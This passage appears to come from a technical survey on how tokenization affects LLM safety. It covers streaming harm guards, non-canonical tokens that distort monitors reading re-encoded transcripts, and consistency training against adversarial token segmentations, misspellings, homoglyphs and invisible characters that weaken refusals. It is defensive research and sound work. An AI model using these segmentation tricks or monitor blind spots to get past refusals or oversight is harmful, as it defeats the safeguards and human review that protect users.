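The boundary labels create a similar problem in training because they mark positions in Qwen3's token sequence, so a developer can't simply reuse them for a guard with another tokenizer. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, avoided this by attaching the labels to text. Their guard, StreamGuard, also estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be, rather than detecting whether it has already become harmful.

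Let x be the user's prompt, y≤t the answer up to token t, and ỹ a possible continuation. A judge O gives the completed answer a harm score between 0 and 1. The expected future harm is

V*(x, y≤t) = E[O(x, y≤t ‖ ỹ)],

where ‖ joins the two pieces of text and E is the average over likely continuations. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, so Kavumba and colleagues estimated it by sampling. Four Llama and Qwen models each wrote four continuations, and Qwen3Guard scored the 16 results. If 12 of them scored 1 and the others 0, the training target for that piece of text would be 0.75.

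The two approaches differ most at the start of an answer. A reply to a dangerous request might begin "First, you will need", which is harmless so far. A boundary detector can correctly label it safe, but StreamGuard should give it a high score if most continuations would be harmful. If the request were for a cake recipe, the same words should score close to zero.

Kavumba and colleagues compared the guards on the Qwen Team's 813 harmful answers. An intervention counted as on time if it came by the end of the sentence the annotators had marked. The false alarm rates come from a separate set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

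| Guard | F1 | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 95.9 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3 8B | 97.5 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, Gemma 3 1B | 98.2 | 92.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. Every answer in the set is harmful, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on the share missed. On six standard benchmarks for responses, StreamGuard led by an average of 1.5 points (81.9 to 80.4). Forecasting may not explain StreamGuard's better results, because the two guards also differ in base model and training data.

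The Gemma result shows that the labels can be used with another tokenizer. Kavumba and colleagues paired each piece of decoded text with its harm estimate, and the Gemma guard was trained on these pairs using its own tokens. It missed fewer harmful answers than the Llama guard of the same size, which missed 5.5%. However, only the training data is independent of the tokenizer, so a Gemma guard that monitors a Qwen policy still has to re-encode unfinished text.

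The evaluation partly avoided this difficulty. To compare the guards at the same points, the researchers decoded each answer one Qwen token at a time and skipped any prefix that wasn't valid text. Skipping these prefixes makes little difference in English, where nearly every token decodes by itself, but it could remove most of the steps in a language that the tokenizer splits into bytes, as it would with the Telugu word.

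Speed also limits how much re-encoding a streaming system can do. The guards in this study took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest needed 97% of the time Llama 3 8B takes to generate a token, so it would have almost no time left to rescore earlier tokens. Llama 3 70B is much slower, and every guard needed less than a tenth of the time it takes to generate a token.

### Two unsafe tokens in a row

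Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only if it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial, which filters out isolated errors. Kavumba and colleagues applied the same rule to StreamGuard. But two tokens cover very different amounts of text in different languages.

The figures in the table are calculated rather than measured. They use the Qwen 3 fragmentation rates for Swahili and Amharic from *The African Language Tax* and assume 1.3 tokens per English word, the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also assume that the guard has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless token, independent of the other tokens.

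| Language | Tokens per word | Words in two tokens | Chance of a false alarm in 100 harmless words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3% |
| Swahili | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.4% |
| Amharic | 6.5 | 0.3 | 6.2% |

The second token usually adds a new word or a large part of one in English, but may add only another piece of the same word in Amharic, so the rule requires less evidence in Amharic. The longer token sequence also gives the guard more chances to make two errors in a row. Real errors are probably not independent, since a guard that misjudges one fragment of a word may well misjudge the next. That would raise all the false alarm rates, probably most in languages whose words are split into many tokens.

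One advantage of the rule there is that waiting for a second token delays the alarm by a smaller part of a word. An operator could make the rule work more evenly across languages by requiring the unsafe labels to cover a minimum number of characters or complete words.

### How often models write non-canonical tokens

A monitor that reads saved transcripts has the whole text, so incomplete words and characters are rarely a problem. But if the system saved only the text, the monitor has to infer which tokens the policy generated. Re-encoding the text gives the canonical tokens, which usually but not always match the ones the policy generated.

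Models can write token sequences that the tokenizer wouldn't produce, because they choose one token at a time and give every token in the vocabulary at least a tiny probability. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that training only on text encoded by the tokenizer doesn't remove this possibility.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens. They had four models write eight answers to each of 256 prompts, decoded and re-encoded the answers, and compared the new token IDs with the originals. The table shows the share of answers in which at least one token differed. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

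| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The affected answers differed in 2.6 tokens on average, so the differing tokens never made up more than 0.08% of the total. Re-encoding merged separate tokens in 201 of the 274 differing passages, moved a boundary in 65 and split a token in 8. Dong and Qin left out three answers that the length limit had cut off in the middle of a character. The decoded text of these answers contained a replacement character both before and after re-encoding, so only a comparison of the bytes revealed the change.

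Other estimates conflict with these. In informal tests from August 2026, one researcher found that up to 5% of tokens were non-canonical in some contexts, but almost none were when the prompt was in English. Larger models produced fewer non-canonical tokens. Another group, which counted whole outputs instead of tokens, found no such decline with size. Dong and Qin's results within the Qwen models better fit a decline with size, but those models differ in generation as well as size.

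The two ways of counting can give very different impressions, especially for long outputs. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a non-canonical passage. A 200-token answer would then have a 2% chance of containing at least one such passage, and a 10,000-token transcript would have a 63% chance. The answers in Dong and Qin's study were at most 200 tokens long, so the low rates they found don't show that the long transcripts of reasoning models and agents are free of such passages.

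### What a re-encoded transcript gets wrong

When a researcher runs a probe on re-encoded text, some activations may belong to positions that the policy never computed. For example, the policy may have generated "keyboard" as [key, board], while re-encoding may produce a single token. One changed token can also alter the activations at every later position, even where the tokens match.

A toy model from the same informal tests shows how misleading the result can be. The two-layer model is too small to add three-digit numbers in one step, but it learned to add them one digit at a time. It writes numbers backwards and pads them with zeros, so 57 + 68 = 125 becomes 750 + 860 = 521. The model produced the answer as three tokens, 5, 2 and 1, computing each separately. After the experimenter saved the text and re-encoded it, each number became a single token. The transcript shrank from 13 positions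 to 7 and appeared to show the model doing the entire addition in one step.

The saved text was correct, but it no longer showed how many steps had produced it. This is a record-keeping error, not a sign that the model was hiding its work. The experimenter trained the toy model directly to write single digits, and ordinary models don't seem to write numbers in non-canonical tokens. No one has shown that a model can learn to avoid a probe this way.

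The effect of re-encoding on safety probes is also uncertain. Wolf and colleagues found that changing a prompt's segmentation can greatly weaken a refusal probe, but they changed many more tokens than the two or three that differ in a typical re-encoded answer. A fair test would save both the token IDs and the text, run the same probe on each version, and count how often its classification changes.

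Another solution is to prevent non-canonical output. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) describes a sampling method that gives zero probability to any next token that would make the output non-canonical and redistributes that probability among the remaining tokens. Re-encoding the finished text would then recover the original tokens. Unlike saving the token IDs, however, this method slightly changes what the model writes.

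### Retokenization drift in reinforcement learning

Engineers who train models by reinforcement learning know this error well. In this training, a model writes an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to write the same tokens again. If the training program receives only the text and re-encodes it, it may adjust the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write. vLLM is a widely used program for running language models, and its report *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as [H, AVING]. Re-encoding turns it into [HAV, ING].

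Dong and Qin tested how much such changes affect training. In a small Qwen model, splitting about one token in 25 changed a training update 56% as much as replacing the batch of data did. That splitting rate is about 50 times the highest rate of differing tokens in their audit, so the result shows that training is sensitive to token boundaries but doesn't measure the harm in practice.

vLLM lists two other causes of drift, and these matter more for monitoring because they can change the text as well as the tokens. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a command line, over many turns. The software around it converts each tool call into structured data and later writes it back as text. This can change the spacing and may even correct the model's formatting errors. The chat template, which arranges the messages into one text with markers for each speaker, can also differ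 between programs. When Dong and Qin constructed test cases, reapplying a template left the earlier text unchanged in only 2 of 6, and rewriting a tool call did so in none of 9.

Templates can remove whole passages. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that Qwen's template can delete the marker that opened the model's earlier reasoning. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes models whose software strips the reasoning from every turn but the last, and coding agents that replace dozens of past turns with a short summary. A monitor that reads only the final version of such a conversation could miss reasoning that led to a harmful action. Unlike retokenization, this loss of text would affect a human reader and a text-based guard as much as a probe.

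Hugging Face's solution for training is to "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The system keeps the sampled IDs in one continuous record, decodes them only to see which tool the model is calling, and encodes only the new text the tool returns. LMSYS (2026) calls this principle "token-in, token-out", and *ProRL Agent* (2026) also passes the original IDs from generation through to training. The method works only if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Of the 19 model families Hugging Face checked, 18 met this condition, and a one-line change to the template fixed the other.

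In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the principle to train an agent that may take more than 300 turns on a task. They preserved the tokens and also fixed which of the model's expert networks processed each token. Together, these changes reduced the average gap between the log-probabilities computed during generation and during training from 0.021 to 0.013. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from preserving the tokens.

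An accurate transcript for monitoring needs the token IDs of both the prompt and the output for every call to the model. Many agents receive their own earlier answers as re-encoded text, so a model may write [H, AVING] in one turn and read [HAV, ING] in the next. He et al. warn that some training systems put the original tokens back into the later prompt, which creates a record of a prompt that the model never received. vLLM has offered both sets of IDs since version 0.10.2, but only if the operator requests them.

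### Probes on live activations

A probe that runs while the policy model is generating its answer needs no transcript or second tokenizer. It reads the activations from the computation that produced the answer, even when the tokens are non-canonical. It may still classify non-canonical output poorly if its training examples were all canonical.

Google uses such probes to detect misuse in the versions of Gemini that it offers to users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that earlier designs did not generalize from short inputs to long ones in tests on cyberattack requests. New designs worked on long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes well, such as conversations with several turns. Probes add little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Pairing them with a language model prompted to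 act as a classifier gave the best accuracy while keeping computation low.

Live probing is hard to set up because servers process many users' requests in one batch to save time, and each request's place in the batch changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes on vLLM, tracks which activations belong to which request and token position. Its inline probes can stop an answer while the model is writing it.

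The main drawback of a probe is that it works only with the model it was trained on. Another model's activations have different meanings and often a different size, and even a new version of the same model may require a new probe. Kavumba and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring guards that read text. A company that uses a model through another company's service usually can't access the model's activations.

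*ProbGuard* needs less access. It reads the policy's most probable next tokens and their probabilities at each step, and predicts whether the answer will become unsafe. It doesn't need activations, but the service has to reveal the probabilities. According to the guard's documentation, results depend on the policy model and its tokenizer, and most of its testing was in English. Two policies that would write the same sentence can divide it into different tokens, so they can give the guard different probabilities.

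## Training models to respond the same way under every segmentation

Besides adding a guard or monitor, a developer can train the policy model on many segmentations of the same text. Researchers first did this in 2018 to improve machine translation, and recent work applies it to refusals. The model learns to read unusual tokens when the developer retokenizes the prompts, and it also learns to write them when the developer retokenizes the answers.

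### Random segmentation in machine translation

In subword regularization, Kudo drew a new random segmentation of a sentence each time the sentence came up in training. The Unigram tokenizer makes this possible because it gives every segmentation t a probability P(t). The chance of drawing t was proportional to P(t)ᵅ, so a lower α gave more variety. In the earlier example, [hug, s] had a probability of 0.001 and [h, ug, s] about 0.0001. If these were the only two candidates, the tokenizer would draw [h, ug, s] 9% of the time with α = 1 and 24% of the time with α = 0.5.

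The method raised most BLEU scores by one or two points, on a 0-to-100 scale of similarity to human translations. It helped more on text unlike the training data. For English patents translated into German, the score rose from 15.6 to 25.8.

BPE doesn't assign probabilities to segmentations, so in *BPE-Dropout*, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) made the tokenizer randomly skip each possible merge, usually with a probability of 10%. If it skips the merge that creates "hug", for example, "hugs" becomes [h, ug, s]. With 250,000 English–French sentence pairs, randomizing the segmentation of only the source sentences, which the model reads, raised the translation score from 26.9 to 28.0, and randomizing the translations as well raised it to 28.4. With 16 million pairs, randomizing only the source sentences still raised the score from 34.4 to 34.8, but randomizing both lowered it to 33.7.

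The training also made models more tolerant of spelling errors. Provilkov and colleagues altered one character in about a tenth of the words in their test sentences. On German–English translation, BPE-dropout improved the score by 1.5 points on clean text and 2.3 points on misspelled text, although the training data had no added misspellings.

### Splitting tokens in language models

BPE-dropout can produce pieces that are missing from a finished model's vocabulary. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting from the canonical tokens and repeatedly replacing a randomly chosen token with two vocabulary tokens that spell the same text. The vocabulary doesn't change, so a developer can apply the method to a model that has already been pretrained.

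Sims and colleagues took a 50-million-parameter model that had trained for 30,000 steps on canonically tokenized text and trained it for 2,000 more steps on randomly split text. After fine-tuning, it answered questions about the letters in words almost perfectly. The same model did much worse when the 2,000 extra steps used canonical tokenization. These experiments tested spelling and arithmetic, not safety.

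Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested whether such training also protects a model against random and adversarial segmentations. They noticed that StochasTok can't reach every segmentation because it splits one token into two at a time. In their example, a vocabulary may allow "revolution" to be segmented as [re, vol, ution] but contain neither "revol" nor "volution", one of which StochasTok would need as an intermediate step. Their alternative, Uniform-K, draws with equal probability from all segmentations at a chosen distance from the canonical one.

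The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about letters in words. It lists the model's accuracy on questions with canonical segmentation and the change, in percentage points, when the segmentation was random.

| Segmentation in fine-tuning | Splits per canonical token | Canonical accuracy | Change under random segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
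| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 1 | 95.0% | −0.3 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 1 | 94.8% | +2.8 |

Adversarial segmentations reduced the canonically trained model's accuracy to 6.1%, compared with 69.6% for a model trained with Uniform-K. Steger and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the wider range of segmentations and the more even sampling, but in their ablation only the wider range made a clear difference. Sampling more evenly from the segmentations StochasTok can already reach brought no significant improvement.

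Even using StochasTok segmentations for examples in the prompt helped. Under attack, a Llama model with eight billion parameters answered 18.8% of the questions correctly when the prompt had five solved examples in canonical tokens, and 50.4% when those examples had StochasTok segmentations. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether a model would refuse a harmful request.

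### A bound on the damage

Steger and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a change of segmentation can alter a model's output. For a transformer with one layer, they bound the average worst-case change in output after at most k token edits by

γ = √2 ‖W‖ (d/(d − 1))² C₁C₂ √k.

W is the input table, d is the number of values in each of its token vectors, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the sizes of the other weights. The proof represents each token as a column with a single 1 in the row for its ID. Replacing one token changes two entries in its column, which is a distance of √2, so k replacements give a distance of at most √(2k). Multiplying that distance by ‖W‖ bounds the change in the vectors that enter the network, and the remaining factors bound how much the layer can amplify it. The bound grows with √k, so four times as many replacements double it.

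The formula doesn't explain why random segmentation helps, because it has no term for the training method. Training could lower the bound only by shrinking the weights, and the proof doesn't show that this happens. The proof also counts edits as one-for-one replacements, whereas splitting a token lengthens the sequence and shifts every later token. Measurements of the model's activations give more direct evidence. After training on random segmentations, different segmentations of the same word produced more similar activations, especially in the later layers.

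### Retokenizing the answer or the prompt

Wolf and colleagues proved two propositions that separate the effects of retokenizing what a model predicts and what it reads. Let q(t | x) be the probability that a random tokenizer encodes text x as token sequence t. The model gives the sequence a probability P(t), and P(x) is the sum of P(t) over every sequence that spells x. If the model has to predict the random sequence, its average loss is

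E[−log P(t)] = E[−log P(x)] + E[H(q(· | x))] + E[KL(q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))].

The first term on the right is the loss on the text itself. H is the entropy of the tokenizer's choice, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities for the segmentations are from the tokenizer's. The proof starts by splitting the prediction into two parts, the text and its segmentation:

−log P(t) = −log P(x) − log P(t | x).

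Averaged over the tokenizer's choices, the last term equals H plus KL. KL can fall to zero but not below, so the loss exceeds the loss on the text by at least H. Training cannot remove this excess because the tokenizer's choice is random.

Suppose the tokenizer encodes "penguin" as [p, enguin] half the time and as [peng, uin] the other half. Even a model that assigns all its probability to the word "penguin" has an average loss of at least −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, which it reaches by giving each segmentation a probability of 0.5. If it gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss would be 1.74 bits. If the tokenizer used only the canonical segmentation, the loss could fall to zero.

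The other proposition covers retokenized prompts. Let x be the prompt, t a random segmentation of it, y the continuation and τ(y) the continuation's canonical tokens. If the loss counts only the continuation, then

E[−log P(τ(y) | t)] = H(y | x) + E[KL(μ(· | x) ‖ P(· | t))] + E[−log P(τ(y) | y, t)].

H(y | x) is the uncertainty about the continuation that remains once the prompt is known, and μ gives the true probabilities of the continuations. The last two terms reach zero if the model predicts those probabilities and always writes canonical tokens, so the minimum loss is H(y | x), the same as in ordinary training. This holds because the tokenizer segments the prompt without using the continuation, and every segmentation decodes to the same prompt. For example, if the right answer to "Can a penguin fly?" is always "No", a model can learn to give it with zero loss whether it receives [p,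 enguin] or [peng, uin].

Other results fit the first proposition. In Steger and colleagues' experiments, pretraining with a StochasTok rate of 0.5 raised a small model's perplexity on canonically tokenized text from 29.8 to 53.1, an increase of about 0.83 bits per token. The model had assigned some of its probability to other segmentations of the same words. Translation quality also fell when Provilkov and colleagues randomized the segmentation of both the source and target text in a large dataset, possibly for a similar reason.

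Wolf and colleagues also measured how many of the tokens models generate after such training are non-canonical. When they heavily retokenized both prompts and answers with StochasTok, adversarial segmentations succeeded on only 4.5% of harmful requests, but 42% of output tokens were non-canonical. At a lower splitting rate, the share was as high as 92%. Training on retokenized prompts alone kept the share under 0.1%. This difference matters for any monitor that re-encodes the model's transcripts.

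### Consistency training step by step

The propositions show that a model can treat all segmentations of a prompt alike without raising the minimum loss. Ordinary training uses canonical prompts, so it doesn't require this. Wolf and colleagues added the requirement through consistency training. Nobody has to write refusals for their method, because the original model already refuses the harmful requests in canonical form.

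The method follows these steps:

1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one as the reference and train the other.
2. Give the reference a prompt in canonical tokens. For methods that compare whole replies, let it write up to 128 tokens.
3. Draw eight random segmentations of the same instruction, leaving the chat markers unchanged. In these experiments they had 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical version on average.
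4. Run the trained copy on the canonical prompt and all eight segmentations, and measure how much its behavior differs from the reference's behavior on the canonical prompt.
5. Update the trained copy using the canonical prompt and the two segmentations with the largest differences.

If d₀ is the difference on the canonical prompt and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest differences on the random segmentations, the loss is

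L = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3.

The d₀ term keeps the model's normal behavior from drifting. Using only the worst two segmentations saves computation, but Wolf and colleagues found that it had no detectable effect on robustness.

Output matching compares the models' next-token probabilities at every position j of the reference's reply y:

d = Σⱼ KL(p_ref(· | τ(x), y<j) ‖ p(· | t, y<j)).

If the reference model begins its reply to a request in the standard tokenization with "I" 90% of the time, the trained copy has to learn to do the same when the request is split into unusual tokens.

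Representation matching compares activations instead. In its main form, it uses only the last token before the reply and averages over all layers:

d = average of ‖h(t) − h_ref(τ(x))‖² / ‖h_ref(τ(x))‖².

Dividing by the size of the reference's activations stops layers with large values from dominating. Another version also compares activations along the reply.

Both forms build on work by Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025). In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, they trained models to respond to a prompt with misleading additions as they would to the prompt alone. Before training on activations, they tested the idea in Google's Gemma 2 2B by replacing the activations of a prompt that suggested a wrong answer with those of the neutral prompt. This raised the share of cases where the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Aswal and Jaiswal also combined output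 and activation matching when they retrained Llama's later layers on respelled prompts.

### What the training needs

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B for 700 steps on a mixture of harmless instructions and harmful AdvBench requests, which made up 28% of the prompts drawn. For each trained model, they then searched for new adversarial segmentations of 200 other AdvBench requests. The last column of the table shows how often the model refused safe prompts from XSTest, which superficially resemble unsafe ones.

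| Training | Attack success, most probable tokens | Attack success, sampled tokens | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.458 | 0.065 |
| The model's own replies, canonical prompts only | 0.325 | 0.426 | 0.102 |
| StochasTok on prompts and answers, rate 0.3 | 0.205 | 0.336 | 0.108 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.235 |
| Output matching | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
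| Representation matching, last prompt token | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.064 |

Training on the model's own replies to canonical prompts helped little, so the improvement came mainly from the varied segmentations. The figures for output matching and representation matching are averages of three training runs that differ only in random seed. Success rates ranged from 0.010 to 0.030 with output matching and from 0.010 to 0.080 with representation matching, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better. Most other figures come from a single run.

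After training, the refusal signal persisted under adversarial segmentation, which suppresses it in the original model. The original refusal probe, without refitting, flagged 92% of the attacked harmful prompts after output matching and 98% after representation matching, up from 32% before training.

The segmentations had to be much finer than the canonical ones. When output matching used StochasTok's milder splits, which added only 28% more tokens, the attack success rate was 0.165 instead of 0.020. Training on mild variation may therefore leave the model vulnerable to more extreme segmentations.

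The training mixture also had to include harmful prompts, because output matching on harmless prompts alone left the attack success rate at 0.315. This training removed about three quarters of the final-layer distance between the activations for retokenized and canonical harmful prompts, but the refusal probe flagged only 33% of the attacked prompts. The remaining distance apparently included the part that mattered for refusal, so average similarity between activations is a poor test of whether the training has worked.

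Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse 46.5% of ordinary instructions. The exact proportion of harmful prompts in a mixture seems less important. With representation matching, a mixture containing 10% harmful prompts gave an attack success rate of 0.035, within the range of runs with the standard mixture.

More segmentations can't replace a varied set of requests, at least for output matching. In Llama-3.2-3B, output matching with 320 harmful prompts reduced sampled attack success from 0.394 to 0.022. With 40 prompts and eight times as many segmentations of each, the rate was 0.206. Training on the 40 prompts without the extra segmentations gave 0.060, so adding them made the result worse. The run with extra segmentations also gave the canonical prompt less weight in the loss, which may have contributed. Representation matching that included the reply was much less sensitive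 to these changes. Its rate was 0.013 with 320 prompts, and with 40 prompts it was 0.013 with the extra segmentations and 0.018 without them. Each of these results comes from one run.

Training that takes less compute can also help. Wolf and colleagues trained on the same mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, using the LoRA method that Ghosh and Jyothi had used across languages. Attack success was 0.120 when the training data used varied segmentations, compared with 0.490 when it used identical canonical copies. Fine-tuning all the weights on harmless instructions and standard answers raised attack success from 0.400 to 0.500, so a developer who adapts a safe model to a new task may make this weakness worse without noticing.

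### Lost accuracy and unnecessary refusals

The next table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Model | What the training matched | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Outputs | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Representations, last prompt token | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
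| OLMo-2-7B | Representations, including the reply | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Outputs | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Representations, last prompt token | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Representations, including the reply | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Outputs | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Representations, last prompt token | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
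| Gemma-3-4B | Representations, including the reply | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

The training lowers OLMo's benchmark scores modestly, and part of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning OLMo on its own replies to canonical prompts lowered its scores by 2.0 points on MMLU, 4.2 on GSM8K and 6.7 on IFEval, about as much as output matching did. Some versions of the training would be hard to justify for the smaller models. For example, Gemma's mathematics score fell from 74.5% to 20.4% when the training matched only the last prompt token.

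Larger models may lose less, but results from three models in different families aren't enough to show this. When Irpan and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Gemma models to ignore misleading suggestions, output matching didn't lower the models' MMLU scores, but that training didn't involve unusual segmentations.

The effect on safe prompts also varied. OLMo's refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest barely changed on average, while Llama's rose from 6% to 19% after output matching and to 11% after representation matching at the last prompt token. Gemma's fell slightly. But after representation matching at the last prompt token, 29% of Gemma's replies were degenerate text, such as one repeated token, so its low refusal rate overstates how often it gave useful answers.

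Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts worked as well as consistency training against adversarial segmentation, but it lowered OLMo's scores by 12.8 points on GSM8K and 18.5 on IFEval. The fine-tuned model's refusal rate on safe prompts also varied widely between runs (9%, 11% and 24%). Wolf and colleagues suggest that training on a model's own replies does less damage because it doesn't shift the model towards another dataset's style.

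### Protection against misspellings

Zheng and colleagues proposed that models treat unusual segmentations as misspellings. If so, the training might also help with misspelled requests. To test this, Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each of the 200 harmful test prompts and encoded the result canonically. The original OLMo model had given no unsafe answers to the correctly spelled prompts, but it gave unsafe answers to 19.5% of the altered ones. The rate was zero after output matching and 1% after representation matching, although neither form of training had included misspellings.

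This shows that spelling errors alone can weaken refusal in English in a small model, with no change of language or framing, which Aswal and Jaiswal's study of mixed Hindi and English couldn't show. Training on one kind of altered input also protects against the other, which suggests that the two failures have a common cause.

The trained models didn't achieve this by refusing everything that looked odd. After output matching, refusals of ordinary instructions with the same number of errors did not increase, but refusals of misspelled safe XSTest prompts rose by 6.4 percentage points. Harmful training examples mattered here too. A model trained by output matching on harmless prompts alone gave unsafe answers to 26.5% of the misspelled harmful prompts, more than the original model.

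Some of the benefit could still come from extra training on AdvBench, which supplied both the training and the test prompts. Running the same misspellings through the model trained only on canonical prompts would help separate this effect from the effect of the segmentations.

### Mixed results on other attacks

Wolf and colleagues also tried two published attacks that change the text. BEAST adds a misleading string after the request, and Charmer changes individual characters in it, choosing changes that work against the model. The table gives attack success rates when the model always writes its most probable next token.

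| Attack and model | Untrained | Outputs | Representations, last prompt token | Representations, including the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST, OLMo-2-7B | 0.655 | 0.816 | 0.455 | 0.745 |
| BEAST, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.410 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.295 |
| BEAST, Gemma-3-4B | 0.465 | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.760 |
| Charmer, OLMo-2-7B | 0.500 | 0.416 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Charmer, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.480 | 0.170 | 0.365 | 0.180 |
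| Charmer, Gemma-3-4B | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.155 | 0.025 |

Output matching made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to BEAST. Only representation matching at the last prompt token reduced BEAST's success in all three models, but it also made Gemma more vulnerable to Charmer. A developer who tested only adversarial segmentation would see a large improvement and miss the increased vulnerability to BEAST or Charmer.

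Gemma's improvement against BEAST is also less reassuring than it looks, because much of it came from the model losing the ability to answer at all. After last-token representation matching, 41% of its replies under this attack were degenerate text. Wolf and colleagues counted these replies as safe, which is reasonable because they contain no harmful instructions, but Llama Guard often labels such text unsafe. With Llama Guard's labels, the attack's success rate would have been 0.640, higher than before training.

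Irpan and colleagues found the opposite ranking for jailbreaks, which output matching reduced more than activation matching did. The two methods worked about equally well against misleading suggestions. Wolf and colleagues suggest that representation matching may have carried over better in their own experiments because two segmentations of a prompt have exactly the same meaning, which is a stronger reason to match their activations than exists for prompts with added text. They didn't test this explanation. The two studies also used different models, attacks and versions of activation matching.

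The protection carried over better to attacks that combined a jailbreak text with an adversarial segmentation. These attacks succeeded on 68% of prompts with the original OLMo model, 24% after output matching and 12% after representation matching at the last prompt token. The jailbreak text alone succeeded on 12%, 16% and 6% of prompts with the same three models. The training therefore removed most of the advantage of changing the segmentation but had much less effect on the jailbreak text.

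## Cleaning the input, replacing the tokenizer, or doing without one

Consistency training changes the model's weights, which can lower its accuracy and expose it to other attacks. Other fixes leave the safety training unchanged and change how text becomes tokens. The easiest ones clean or check the input. Replacing or removing the tokenizer is a bigger change, because the model must then be trained to process the new input.

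### Converting unusual characters

Unicode normalization rewrites characters that the standard treats as equivalent into one form. The mildest version, NFC, only unifies different ways of storing the same character. A computer can store é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent, and without normalization a tokenizer may split the two differently. A stronger version, NFKC, also turns styled letters, such as bold mathematical ones, into plain letters. Many tokenizers already include a normalization step (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025, *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*).

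NFKC would close the gap for requests in bold letters, which Llama and Tülu could read perfectly but refused much less often than requests in plain text. It doesn't fix misspellings or decode Base64, and it leaves the Cyrillic "a" unchanged because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a styled Latin one. A stricter filter could replace Cyrillic letters with their Latin lookalikes, but it would corrupt Russian and Bulgarian text. Limiting the replacement to words that mix the two alphabets would avoid most of this damage.

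NFKC also destroys information. It turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 2⁵ becomes 25, and it removes the bold type that often distinguishes a vector from a number in mathematics. A service can avoid this damage by cleaning only the guard's copy of the message and sending the original to the policy model. The guard then receives plain letters, but the cleaning doesn't improve the policy model's own refusals.

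### Removing invisible characters

Deleting invisible characters removes instructions that human readers can't see. It also rejoins words split by zero-width characters, which restores their usual tokens. Visible changes, such as misspellings and homoglyphs, remain.

A filter that deleted every invisible character would damage ordinary writing. Persian uses a zero-width character to separate parts of a word without a space, and several South Asian scripts use similar characters to control how letters combine. Many emoji are simpler emoji joined by an invisible character, so the filter would split a family emoji into separate people. A better filter would keep these characters where the script or emoji needs them and delete them elsewhere.

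### Accepting text but not token IDs

If the server encodes all input, outside users can't retokenize a request, because, as Wolf and colleagues note, a deterministic encoder ties each text to a single token sequence. This also doesn't damage the text. But the misspelled prompts that weakened OLMo's refusals already used the canonical encoding, so server-side encoding would not have stopped them. It also lets through under-trained tokens and text in languages that the tokenizer splits into many small pieces, although a server could add a replacement table like GlitchPatch's for the under-trained tokens.

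Some customers have good reasons to send token IDs, such as continuing an agent's conversation from the exact tokens it generated. The server can then decode the sequence t, encode the text again, and accept the input only if

τ(κ(t)) = t.

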